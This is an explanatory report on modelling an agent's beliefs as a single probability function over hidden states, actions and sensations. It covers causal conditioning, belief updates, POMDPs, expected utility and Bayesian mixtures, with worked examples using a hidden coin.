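# Representing an agent's beliefs as a probability function over world state, actions and sensations

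## What is the single probability function, and what are its parts?

A subjective probability function represents an agent's degrees of belief as numbers that obey the rules of probability. One such function can represent all the beliefs that an agent acting over time has about a world it only partly observes. Given a sequence of actions, the function assigns a probability to each possible sequence of world states and sensations. Versions of it appear in information theory, reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) and the theory of agency, under different names and with conflicting notation.

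### Degrees of belief

An agent makes poor decisions if it simply assumes that things are true or false. The textbook chapter *Probability* illustrates this with seat belts. Someone who assumes there will be no accident won't bother to wear one, and someone who assumes there will be an accident will stay home. Wearing a seat belt makes sense only to someone who thinks an accident is unlikely but possible, so an agent needs a way to represent degrees of belief between true and false.

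A probability expresses such a belief as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to a coin showing heads, the number describes the agent's ignorance, not the coin. These probabilities are subjective in the sense that they belong to the agent, without being arbitrary. Two agents with different information can assign different probabilities to the same proposition, and both can be reasoning well. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently gave this view its modern form in work published in the 1930s.

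The rules are few. Take all the possible worlds, each one a complete way that things could be, and give each a weight of zero or more so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. To take account of evidence e, strike out the worlds in which e is false and scale up the rest until they add up to 1 again. The result is conditional probability:

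P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e)

Suppose there are ten equally likely shapes, of which five are circles, four are unfilled and one is both. The probability of a circle is 0.5. Given that the shape is unfilled, it drops to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If P(e) is 0, no worlds remain after ruling out those inconsistent with e, and the formula is undefined.

The chain rule expresses the probability of a conjunction as a product of conditional probabilities: P(x, y, z) = P(x) × P(y | x) × P(z | x, y), and so on for any number of terms. The probability function for an agent follows directly from this rule.

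### The loop between agent and world

The agent sends an action, a, to the world. The world passes from one hidden state, s, to another, and the agent receives a sensation, o (often called an "observation", "percept" or "input"). Then the agent acts again. A state is hidden only in the sense that the agent does not see it directly. State and sensation are easy to confuse when the sensors are good, but the delivery robot in *Probability* illustrates the difference. The robot knows which pattern its sensor has just registered, but it could be wrong about whether there is a person in front of it.

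The actions and sensations up to a given time make up the agent's history. A policy is a rule that assigns to each history either a next action or probabilities for the possible next actions. The policy cannot depend directly on the hidden state, because the agent can learn about that state only through its history.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that unrolling a feedback loop over time leaves the time index ambiguous until someone decides which side goes first. Authors decide differently, which causes needless confusion in the literature. *The Bayesian Agent* (royf, 2012), a blog post on the same loop, puts sensation t before action t. From here on, this report puts action t first. The world starts in state s_0; the agent takes action a_1; the world moves to s_1 and the agent receives sensation o_1; the agent takes action a_2, and so on up to step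 T. An agent that observes the world before doing anything still fits this convention if its first action changes nothing.

### The product formula

With the order fixed, the whole function fits on one line:

P(s_0, …, s_T, o_1, …, o_T ‖ a_1, …, a_T) = b_0(s_0) × κ(s_1, o_1 | s_0, a_1) × … × κ(s_T, o_T | s_(T−1), a_T)

The term b_0(s_0) is the prior probability that the world starts in state s_0. Each κ term covers one turn of the loop and gives the probability that the world moves to a particular new state and the agent receives a particular sensation, given the previous state and the agent's action. The probability of a whole course of events is the probability of its starting state multiplied by one κ term for each step. The name "model kernel" for κ comes from *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is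 a decision problem with this kind of hidden state plus a reward.

The actions are written to the right of the double bar because the function takes them as given. It gives the probability of what follows if the agent tosses a coin or leaves it alone, but not how likely the agent is to do either. Whether an agent also needs probabilities for its own actions is a separate dispute.

The product formula is shorter than what the chain rule alone gives. For a fixed sequence of actions, the chain rule gives a factor for each step that depends on every earlier state, every earlier sensation and the whole sequence of actions, including later ones. The product formula simplifies each factor by assuming that later actions don't affect earlier events, and that the latest state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. It also assumes that the same κ applies at every step. Some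 environments violate these assumptions.

The formula requires far fewer numbers than a complete list of probabilities. In a world with two states, two actions and two sensations, there are 1,024 possible action sequences over ten steps. For each of them there are about 2.1 million possible sequences of states and sensations, so a complete list would need more than two billion probabilities. The formula generates all of them from two numbers for b_0 and sixteen for κ.

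κ(s', o | s, a) is often the product of two functions, which royf writes separately. The first, p(s' | s, a), describes how actions change the world, and the second, σ(o | s'), describes how the new state produces sensations. Biehl and Virgo's kernel is slightly more general because it allows the sensation to depend on the old state as well as the new one. For example, if a coin clicks when it turns over, the click depends on both the old face and the new one.

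The modeller has some choice about what goes in κ and what goes in the state. royf gives the example of a Mars rover. Its designers know the gravity on Mars and build the rover for it, so gravity goes into the fixed dynamics. They don't know what the wind will be at the landing site, so the actual wind is part of the hidden state. Expectations about how wind behaves, such as how quickly it tends to change, go into the dynamics.

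A commenter on the post, Richard Kennaway, objected that p and σ describe the world, while the agent has only its sequence of observations. royf conceded most of this and replied that a designer can build p and σ into the way the agent updates its memory without the agent being "aware" of their values. That is a fair answer about engineering, but a more direct answer for a function that holds beliefs is that κ belongs to the agent's model, whatever the world is really like. Biehl and Virgo say explicitly that the agent assumes the hidden state, which need not match any state of the true external world. An agent with a bad κ can therefore calculate correctly and still be wrong about the world.

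To predict only the agent's sensations, we can add up the probabilities of all the courses that share the same sensations. This removes the hidden states and leaves P(o_1, …, o_T ‖ a_1, …, a_T), a function from actions to probabilities of sensations. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) call this the environment channel in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. Ehrlich and colleagues calculate it the same way, multiplying an initial distribution by one factor per step and summing over the hidden states.

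### A hidden coin

The smallest useful example is a coin under a cover. It shows 0 or 1, and the agent never sees it. The action "toss" tosses the coin again, and the action "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the coin that is wrong with probability 0.2. At the start, the agent gives each face probability 0.5. The set-up comes from Baltieri and colleagues, who let the error rate be anything between 0 and 0.5 and use the coin to study how many states a model of an environment needs.

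Here is κ for the coin in full. Each row is a present state and an action, and each column is a possible outcome.

| Coin now, action | New coin 0, reading 0 | New coin 0, reading 1 | New coin 1, reading 0 | New coin 1, reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, toss | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1, toss | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0, hold | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, hold | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Every row adds up to 1. The two "toss" rows are identical because the result of a toss doesn't depend on what the coin showed before. The zeros in the "hold" rows rule out a coin that turns over by itself.

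Now suppose the agent tosses and then holds. In one possible course, the coin starts at 0, lands on 1, is correctly read as 1, stays on 1 and is then wrongly read as 0. The probability of this course is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. There are 32 such courses for these two actions (many with probability 0), and their probabilities add up to 1.

Summing over the two outcomes of the toss gives the probability of each pair of readings. Two readings of 1 occur if the toss lands on 1 and both readings are right, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, or if it lands on 0 and both are wrong, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total is 0.34. Two readings of 0 also have probability 0.34, and each of the mixed pairs has 0.16. If the agent tosses twice instead, the second reading is independent of the first and all four pairs have probability 0.25.

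### Why the bar is double

The double bar differs from ordinary conditioning when the agent chooses its actions based on its sensations.

The agent's policy might be to toss first, then hold if the reading was 1 and toss again if it was 0. An onlooker who knows the policy but sees only the actions, a toss and then a hold, can infer that the first reading was 1, because the agent would have tossed again after a 0. The formula for conditional probability gives the same result. The agent tosses and then holds with probability 0.5, and the probability of those actions together with a first reading of 1 is also 0.5, so the probability of a first reading of 1 given those actions is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

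The double bar gives 0.5. If the sequence "toss, hold" arrives from outside, step by step, whatever the readings turn out to be, then the first reading is as uncertain as the toss that produced it. The decision to hold comes afterwards and reveals nothing about it. The gap runs through all the readings:

| Two readings, actions toss then hold | Ordinary conditioning under the policy | Double bar |
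|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 1, 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

Both columns are correct. Under this policy the hold is a clue, so the onlooker is right to treat it as one. The other column is for an agent that has not yet moved and is working out what would happen if it tossed and then held. If that agent used ordinary conditioning, it would conclude that planning to hold guarantees a first reading of 1, and it would give a second reading of 1 a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5.

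The formal definition makes the difference very small on the page. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, a monograph on information flow between sequences, define the double bar as a product over time steps:

P(o_1, …, o_T ‖ a_1, …, a_T) = the product, over all t, of P(o_t | o_1, …, o_(t−1), a_1, …, a_t)

In the ordinary chain rule for P(o_1, …, o_T | a_1, …, a_T), every factor is conditioned on the entire action sequence a_1, …, a_T. Here, the factor for o_t is conditioned on actions only up to a_t. For two readings of 1 in the coin example, the step-by-step product is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, whereas ordinary conditioning gives 1 × 0.68 = 0.68. Only the first factor differs, because ordinary conditioning uses the later hold as evidence about the earlier reading.

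The product formula guarantees this feature. The last factor, κ(s_T, o_T | s_(T−1), a_T), sums to 1 over all possible final states and sensations, whatever a_T is. The probability of everything before the last action therefore doesn't depend on that action. Repeating the sum shows the same for a_(T−1) and each earlier action. Baltieri and colleagues state this property as a condition on channels, which requires two action sequences that agree up to some time to give the same probabilities for the sensations up to that time.

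Building the function from κ also defines probabilities that ordinary conditioning leaves undefined. Under the policy above, the agent never holds after a reading of 0, so the conditional probability of the next reading in that case is 0/0. The κ table still determines this probability. After a toss and a reading of 0, the coin shows 1 with probability 0.2, so after a hold the next reading is 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Baltieri and colleagues describe the actions as a sequence "supplied to the channel", which need not have positive probability. An agent needs this property to evaluate options it will reject, because those action sequences never occur.

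Tsur and colleagues measure the difference between ordinary conditioning and the double bar by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions). They show that this divergence, averaged over action sequences, equals the information flowing back from sensations to actions. This information is how much past sensations help to predict each next action, beyond what past actions already reveal, summed over the steps. For the coin, every pair of readings that can occur under the policy gets twice the probability from ordinary conditioning that it gets from the double bar, so the divergence is one bit. The feedback is also one bit, because the agent's second action completely reveals its first reading.

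If the agent settles its actions in advance, or picks them at random independently of its sensations, no information flows from its sensations back to its actions and the two kinds of conditioning agree, so the distinction rarely comes up for experiments with a fixed schedule. At the other extreme, Tsur and colleagues describe two sequences of fair random bits in which each new term of one copies the previous term of the other. If the copying sequence represents actions and the copied one represents sensations, the actions have no influence on the sensations, yet an observer who conditions on the actions in the ordinary way can work out every sensation that the agent has copied.

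The idea comes from engineers who studied the same loop in communication lines. James Massey's *Causality, Feedback and Directed Information* (1990) deals with channels with feedback, where the sender's next symbol may depend on what the receiver has already received. Massey built on the work of Hans Marko, who began in the 1960s with two-way communication between people and also applied his measures to a pair of monkeys. According to *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009), Massey wrote the joint probability of the two sequences as a product of two step-by-step terms, and Gerhard Kramer later named the idea causal conditioning. The double bar is also Kramer's notation, according to *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2009).

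In the terms used here, Massey's product is:

P(a_1, …, a_T, o_1, …, o_T) = P(a_1, …, a_T ‖ o_1, …, o_(T−1)) × P(o_1, …, o_T ‖ a_1, …, a_T)

The term with the actions on the left is the policy written out over time, which gives the probability of each action given the history before it. The term with the sensations on the left is the environment channel. For the run "toss, reading 1, hold, reading 1", the policy term is 1, because the policy fixes both actions, and the environment term is 0.34. Ordinary conditioning instead splits the 0.34 into 0.5 for the two actions and 0.68 for the readings given the actions, and both numbers change with the policy. In Massey's split, a new policy changes only the policy term, so an agent can compare any number of policies using one fixed set of beliefs about the world.

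## How do beliefs change as the agent acts and senses?

The product formula gives probabilities for whole courses of events. Partway through a course, the agent's belief state, b, gives the probability of each possible current hidden state, given the agent's actions and sensations so far. The rule for revising b follows from the product formula by ordinary conditional probability, so the agent doesn't need a separate one.

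### Deriving the update

Fix the agent's actions so far. Strike out every course whose sensations differ from the ones the agent received, sort the remaining courses by the state they have reached, and add up the probabilities in each group. Call the total for state s its weight, w(s). Now the agent takes action a and receives sensation o. Every surviving course that reaches s' extends a course that had reached some earlier state s, and the extension adds one κ factor. The new weights are therefore:

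w'(s') = Σ_s κ(s', o | s, a) w(s)

Scaling the weights until they add up to 1 turns them into probabilities. The agent can do this at every step, since multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change their proportions. The result is the belief update:

b'(s') = Σ_s κ(s', o | s, a) b(s) / Σ_(s,s″) κ(s″, o | s, a) b(s)

The numerator is the probability that the world moves to s' and the agent receives o. The denominator sums this probability over all possible new states, which gives the probability of receiving o. *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (2016) builds the update the same way, from the joint probability of the next state and observation.

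If κ is the product of p(s' | s, a) and σ(o | s'), the calculation has three stages:

1. Predict: work out how probable each new state is after the action, Σ_s p(s' | s, a) b(s).
2. Weight: multiply each of these probabilities by σ(o | s'), the probability of the sensation in that state.
3. Renormalise: divide by the total.

An agent can learn more from a noisy sensor by assigning probabilities to states than by only ruling states out. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 2018) describes an agent that knows only that its sensor is never off by more than 2 units. If its readings range from 2.8 to 3.1, it can conclude only that the true value is between 1.1 and 4.8, no matter how many readings it takes. If it also assigns a probability to each size of error, repeated readings near 3 make it increasingly confident that the value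 is close to 3.

The update also takes much less computation than going through every possible sequence of hidden states. In a world with two states, 2,048 different sequences could have produced the same list of ten sensations. The update needs four multiplications per step, or forty in all, plus the scaling.

The policy doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the agent's policy gave a probability of 0.3 to the action it has just taken. That factor depends only on the history, so it multiplies the weight of every surviving course equally and cancels when the agent renormalises. *Introduction*, a chapter of online course notes on partially observed systems, includes this as a lemma. The reason, royf writes in a comment, is that the agent can't act on unseen information. An agent that remembers its readings therefore learns nothing about the coin from its own decision to hold. The onlooker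 who worked out the first reading from the hold learned something only because they hadn't seen that reading. The argument would fail if someone who could see under the cover chose the actions.

Like any conditional probability, the update is undefined if the agent gave the evidence a probability of 0. For example, an agent that believes its coin sensor is perfect cannot update its beliefs if it reads 1, holds, and then reads 0.

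### Four steps with the coin

Suppose the agent with the covered coin tosses, holds twice and tosses again, and reads 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| Action | Belief in 1 before the reading | Reading | Probability of that reading | Belief in 1 after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toss | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| hold | 0.8 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.941 |
| hold | 0.941 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.8 |
| toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

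In the second row, holding leaves the prediction at 0.8. The probability that the coin is on 1 and the reading is 1 is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that the coin is on 0 and the reading is 1 is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The new belief that the coin is on 1 is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941.

The probabilities in the fourth column multiply to 0.04, which is the value of the environment channel for these four readings under these four actions. An agent therefore calculates the channel's value as it updates its beliefs.

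The pattern is easier to see in odds. A reading of 1 multiplies the odds on face 1 by four, a reading of 0 divides them by four, and a toss resets them to even. The 0 in the third row therefore exactly cancels the 1 before it, and the belief returns to 0.8. The final toss makes all three earlier readings irrelevant to the present face, because they were evidence about the face before that toss.

The same readings can lead to different beliefs after different actions. If the agent tosses and then holds, two readings of 1 have probability 0.34 and leave it with a belief of 0.941. If it tosses twice, the same readings have probability 0.25 and leave it with a belief of 0.8, because the second toss replaced the result that the first reading described. The agent therefore needs to remember its actions as well as its readings to know which belief to hold.

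An agent's beliefs depend on its kernel as much as on its actions. royf imagines 100 recording studios, each in use on a given day with probability 0.5. A red light outside each one signals a session, except at one rogue studio where the signal is reversed. Three people stand outside a studio with its light on. The first knows nothing about the lights and still gives a probability of 0.5 that the studio is in use. The second knows that one of the hundred studios is rogue, but not which one, and gives 0.99. The third knows that this is the rogue studio and gives 0.

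royf's moral was that nobody can call a Bayesian update a move in the wrong direction, since each person reasoned correctly from what they knew. A commenter, Kindly, replied that someone is still updating in the wrong direction, even if we don't know who. The two were using "wrong" in different senses, since an update can be correct given κ even when κ is false.

### Why the belief state can replace the history

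Suppose the agent has reached time t and is considering some sequence of later actions. Given its history, the probability of a future course is:

b_t(s_t) × κ(s_(t+1), o_(t+1) | s_t, a_(t+1)) × κ(s_(t+2), o_(t+2) | s_(t+1), a_(t+2)) × …

The agent's history affects its predictions only through the belief state b_t. If two histories lead to the same belief state, the agent assigns the same probabilities to every future, whatever it does next. To update its beliefs, the agent needs only the old belief state, its latest action and its latest sensation, so it can discard everything older.

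Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, turns this into a test for any proposed summary of the history, and the belief state passes it. The summary must give the same probabilities as the full history, both for the present state and for the next sensation after each action.

The reduction is large even for the coin. Ten steps with two actions and two readings allow 1,048,576 histories, and a policy has to specify an action for each. But the belief depends only on the surplus of 1s over 0s since the last toss. After ten steps, that surplus can take 21 values, so there are only 21 possible belief states.

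Sometimes an even shorter description is enough. In an exercise in *Introduction*, a machine wears out, and the agent learns its condition only by inspecting it. The agent needs to track only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then, because these two facts determine the whole belief state.

The belief state summarizes the present and can lose information about the past. Suppose the agent tosses, reads 1, tosses again and reads 0. Its belief that the coin now shows 1 is 0.2. If the first reading had been 0 instead, its present belief would be the same. But the probability that the *first* toss landed on 1 is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. An agent with a bet on the first toss therefore has to include the first toss's result in the hidden state, where the update will preserve it.

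Delays call for the same remedy. Hauskrecht notes that the belief state is not sufficient when observations or actions take effect late. If each coin reading described the face two steps earlier, beliefs about the present face alone wouldn't predict the next reading. Adding the previous face to the state fixes this, though the model then has four states instead of two. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out more generally that the Markov property (the present state contains everything relevant to the future) is a property of a model, not of the system it describes. If the next state depends on a limited number of earlier states, a larger model can include them in its present state.

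### POMDPs, the standard special case

Most work on hidden states uses POMDPs. In a POMDP, κ always splits into a transition model for the new state and a sensor model for the sensation. The definition often includes a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Åström (1965) worked out the central theory in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. According to Bowyer's *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021), the paper derives the recursive belief update and shows that, when the agent chooses its actions based on its belief state, the next belief state depends on the past only through the present one. A decision problem with a hidden state is therefore equivalent to one with a visible state, the belief state. An agent always knows its own belief state, so methods for fully observed problems apply. However,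 even for the two-sided coin, the new problem has a continuum of states, one for every number between 0 and 1.

Bowyer believes this was the first appearance of what researchers now call belief space. Hauskrecht credits the POMDP model to both Alvin Drake's 1962 work and Åström. The subject then developed mainly in operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought its techniques into artificial intelligence with *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998).

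In Åström's model, actions change the state but have no direct effect on the sensor. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) describes the opposite case, in which a radar operator chooses where to point the beam and what waveform to send. These choices affect what the radar detects but not where the target flies. The modern definition allows both kinds of effect, so an action can be worth taking only for the information it provides.

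It is less clear whether the split in κ reduces generality. *A Class of Solvable Markov Decision Models with Incomplete Information* (2019) describes the older model of decisions with incomplete information as more general than POMDPs, but *Convergence of Probability Measures and Markov Decision Models with Incomplete Information* (2014) treats it as the special case of a POMDP in which the observation is part of the state.

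Both can be right, because the POMDP is narrower for a fixed set of states but loses nothing once the modeller can add more. In the example of the coin that clicks when it turns over, a sensor model that depends only on the new face can't produce the click. If the state records both the face and whether there was a click, the sensor can report the click from the state.

### From beliefs to choices

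To choose between policies, the agent needs a utility for each course of events, a number that measures how much it values that course. The expected utility of a policy is the average over all courses, weighted by how probable they are under that policy:

EU(policy) = Σ U(course) × P(actions ‖ sensations) × P(states, sensations ‖ actions)

The middle term is the policy written out over time, and the last term is the agent's subjective probability function. If the policy is deterministic, the middle term is 1 for courses that follow the policy and 0 for the rest. The expected utility is then a sum of the probability function's entries, each multiplied by a utility.

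Suppose the agent can toss the coin or hold it, and gets a utility of 1 if the coin ends on 1 and 0 otherwise. One policy is to toss first, then hold after a reading of 1 and toss again after a reading of 0. With probability 0.4, the first toss lands on 1 and the sensor reads it correctly, so the agent holds and gets a utility of 1. With probability 0.5, the first reading is 0 and the agent tosses again. The second toss lands on 1 half the time, which adds 0.25, so the policy's expected utility is 0.65. Ignoring the reading gives 0.5, and doing the reverse (holding after a 0, tossing after a 1) gives 0.35.

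The utility here depends on the coin and not on the reading, which is one practical reason to keep hidden states in the function. Many agents care about how the world is and not just how it looks to them, and a function over sensations alone doesn't directly give the probabilities they need.

The agent can get the same answer by working backwards from belief states. With one action left and a belief of b in face 1, holding is worth b and tossing is worth 0.5, so the better choice is worth the larger of the two. After the first toss, the belief is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. These beliefs are worth 0.8 and 0.5, which again average 0.65. The backward method finds the best policy without evaluating each one separately.

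Åström also proved that the best result an agent can achieve lies between the best it could do with no sensor readings and the best it could do if it saw the full state. For the coin, these bounds are 0.5 and 0.75. The noisy sensor therefore raises the agent's result by 0.15, and a perfect sensor would raise it by another 0.10.

For any fixed plan, expected utility is an average of what the plan achieves from each possible starting state, weighted by the belief state b, so it is a straight line when plotted against b. The value of a belief state is the expected utility of the best plan there, so its plot is the upper edge of all these lines. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, credits this result to Smallwood and Sondik (1973). If the agent looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, a finite set of lines gives the value of all the infinitely many belief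 states.

Updating a belief about the coin is trivial, but planning with it soon becomes difficult because the finite set can be enormous. With two actions and two readings, there are 8 plans for two steps, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. For ten steps, the number has 308 digits. The agent can drop the many lines that never reach the upper edge, but Krishnamurthy still judges exact solutions feasible only when there are few states, actions and observations.

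### Beliefs without a list of worlds

The probability function specifies what the agent believes, but not how it stores or calculates those beliefs. The agent doesn't have to store a number for every possible world and go through the whole list after each sensation, which no agent could do for a world of realistic size.

Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that tracks its location (five options), the tidiness of a laboratory (five levels) and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. That makes 400 states, and a full transition table for one action has 160,000 entries. Ten more yes-or-no facts would raise the number of states to 409,600. They instead describe the world by its features and record only which features affect which. Fetching coffee, for example, depends on the robot's location and changes whether it has coffee, but doesn't involve the mail.

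A diagram of such dependencies grows roughly in proportion to the number of features if each feature depends on only a few others, whereas a list of worlds grows exponentially. A model can also reuse its parts, as a program does when it calls the same routine many times. One description of how doors work covers every door in the building, so a small model can describe a much larger world.

The same structure limits the computation needed to update beliefs and choose actions. If the robot finds the mailbox empty, it has no reason to revise its beliefs about the laboratory. To decide between fetching coffee and collecting mail, it needs only the difference in expected utility, not the total for each, so it can ignore everything that would turn out the same either way.

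A simple description of the world's dynamics doesn't guarantee a simple belief state, because a single reading that depends on two features can make the agent's beliefs about them depend on each other. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) mentions two common ways of avoiding the full calculation. A Kalman filter keeps only a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and a particle filter replaces the full distribution with a sample of possible states. Researchers still don't know how best to update very large models built from reusable parts. An agent that saves time by storing old results may fail to revise some of them when new evidence arrives. Its stored beliefs can then contradict one another, and until it repairs them, no single probability function describes them all exactly.

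## How can the same function hold beliefs about how the world works?

In every calculation so far, the agent knew κ. It didn't know which face the coin showed, but it knew that a toss gives each face probability 0.5 and that the sensor errs one time in five. Most agents are also unsure about rules like these. The existing probability function can hold beliefs about the rules too, so the agent doesn't need a second function that ranges over possible kernels.

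Suppose the hold button might be broken. Pressing it leaves the coin alone if the button works and tosses the coin if the button is broken. The agent starts by giving each possibility probability 0.5.

### The law as part of the state

The agent can treat the button's condition as part of the hidden state, which gives four states, one for each combination of face and button condition. The new kernel uses the old kernel's "hold" row when the button works and its "toss" row when the button is broken, and it assigns zero probability to the button's condition changing. Each state starts with probability 0.25, and the belief update is unchanged.

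Suppose the agent tosses and reads 1, then holds and reads 1 again.

| Hidden state | Weight after both readings | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Button works, coin on 1 | 0.16 | 0.542 |
| Button works, coin on 0 | 0.01 | 0.034 |
| Button broken, coin on 1 | 0.10 | 0.339 |
| Button broken, coin on 0 | 0.025 | 0.085 |

The weights add up to 0.295. The agent now assigns probability 0.576 to the button working and 0.881 to the coin showing 1. This single update changed its beliefs about both the coin's current face and the rules of the world.

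The same method works when the agent can see the state but doesn't know the rules. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes a decision problem with a visible state and partly unknown transition probabilities, and turns it into a POMDP by adding the unknown parameters to the state. Those parameters are the only hidden part of the new state.

### The law as an average over candidates

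The agent can instead keep one environment channel for each candidate set of rules and average them. Call the candidates ν_1, ν_2 and so on, and give each a prior weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1. The average is a mixture:

ξ(o_1, …, o_T ‖ a_1, …, a_T) = Σ_i w_i ν_i(o_1, …, o_T ‖ a_1, …, a_T)

The probability of two readings of 1 after a toss and a hold is 0.34 if the button works and 0.25 if it is broken. Under the mixture, it is 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.295, which matches the total of the weights in the table above.

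The two methods always agree. To prove this, suppose candidate i has its own prior over starting states, b_0^i, and its own kernel, κ_i. The enlarged state (s, i) has prior w_i b_0^i(s). Its kernel equals κ_i(s', o | s, a) for a move from (s, i) to (s', i), and 0 for any move that changes i. By the product formula, a course can have positive probability only if i stays the same throughout, and its probability is then w_i times its probability under candidate i. Adding up the probabilities of the courses with a particular i and the same sensations gives w_i ν_i(o ‖ a), and adding these up over i gives ξ. Conversely, if some part of a model's state never changes, grouping the courses by the value of that part expresses the model as a mixture.

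The agent's belief in candidate i is its share of the total:

w_i(t) = w_i ν_i(o_1, …, o_t ‖ a_1, …, a_t) / ξ(o_1, …, o_t ‖ a_1, …, a_t)

A candidate's posterior weight is its prior weight multiplied by the probability, under that candidate, of the sensations the agent actually received, scaled so that the posterior weights of all candidates add up to 1.

| Actions | Readings | Probability if the button works | Probability if it is broken | Belief that it works |
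|---|---|---|---|---|
| toss, hold | 1, 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| toss, hold | 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.390 |
| toss, hold, hold | 1, 1, 1 | 0.26 | 0.125 | 0.675 |
| toss, toss | any pair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Veness, Ng and colleagues prove in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) that a mixture of environments is itself an environment. In each environment in the mixture, an action doesn't affect the probabilities of earlier sensations, and averaging preserves this property. An agent can therefore plan with a mixture as it would with a single known environment. The mixture predicts the next sensation by averaging the environments' predictions using their current posterior weights.

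The agent needs to use the current weights. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that the prior is over whole environments and that reusing the prior weights at every step would generally give a different model. After the toss, the hold and two readings of 1, the mixture gives a probability of 0.653 to a third 1 if the agent holds again. An agent that went back to equal weights at every step would give it 0.632 and would never learn anything about the button.

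The policy cancels here as it does in the belief update, so the agent's decisions are not evidence for any candidate. They would be evidence if the candidates also predicted the agent's actions, as they do in a variant of the theory that Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

### Laws, states and chance

Because of the equivalence, a designer can choose whether to model something as a law or as part of the state. The designers of royf's Mars rover put gravity in the dynamics and the wind in the hidden state, but a designer who wasn't sure about the gravity could make it a hidden quantity that never changes. A designer who didn't know how quickly the wind tends to shift could do the same with that rate. royf says an agent could in principle treat all of physics this way, since a future physicist may show that the accepted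 laws are wrong. But treating more things as hidden enlarges the space of possible beliefs, which makes learning harder.

In practice, evidence about a law doesn't go out of date, unlike evidence about a changing state. If the agent tosses the coin again, its earlier readings are still evidence about the button, though not about the new face. Some cases fall in between. If a working button broke with probability 0.01 at each press, its condition would be an ordinary changing state, and old evidence about it would slowly lose its value. According to royf, this is why reinforcement learning treats unknown, fixed quantities specially. Not knowing them makes the space of beliefs so large that it needs special algorithms, which are possible because the quantities are fixed.

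The modeller can also treat chance in the world as uncertainty in the agent. A list could specify in advance how every toss will land and which readings will be wrong. Given this list, nothing in the coin's world is random, and the original model is an average over all possible lists. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) uses the same general point, treating noisy environments as mixtures of deterministic ones. The function gives the same probabilities whether the modeller describes the coin as random or as determined in a way that the agent doesn't know.

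The unknown law is often a table of probabilities rather than a yes-or-no fact like the state of the button. If the agent could see the states, it could start with a small count for every possible outcome, add 1 whenever an outcome occurs, and use each outcome's share of the total as its probability. When the states are hidden, it can't tell which count to raise. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) therefore puts the counts into the hidden state, so that the agent has beliefs about what the right counts are. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits this method to Ross and colleagues (2008). The method needs no new principle, but the number of possible counts grows with every step.

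### What the agent is sure to learn

Suppose the true environment is one of the candidates and has a positive weight, w. The learning problem is then realizable. Since every term in a mixture is zero or more, the total can't be less than any single term:

ξ(o ‖ a) ≥ w × (the true probability of o given a)

This property is called dominance. The mixture may give the actual sensations a lower probability than the true hypothesis does, but lower by at most a factor of 1/w, however long the history gets. The theory's guarantees about learning all follow from this inequality.

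The simplest case is a true environment that involves no chance. Suppose that at each step the agent guesses the sensation it considers most probable. Whenever it guesses wrong, the sensation that occurred had a probability of at most 0.5, because the guessed sensation was at least as probable. So each mistake at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence. By dominance, that probability never falls below w, the truth's starting weight. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that the number of mistakes is at most log_2(1/w). If the truth started with a weight of one in a million, the agent would make at most 19 mistakes ever.

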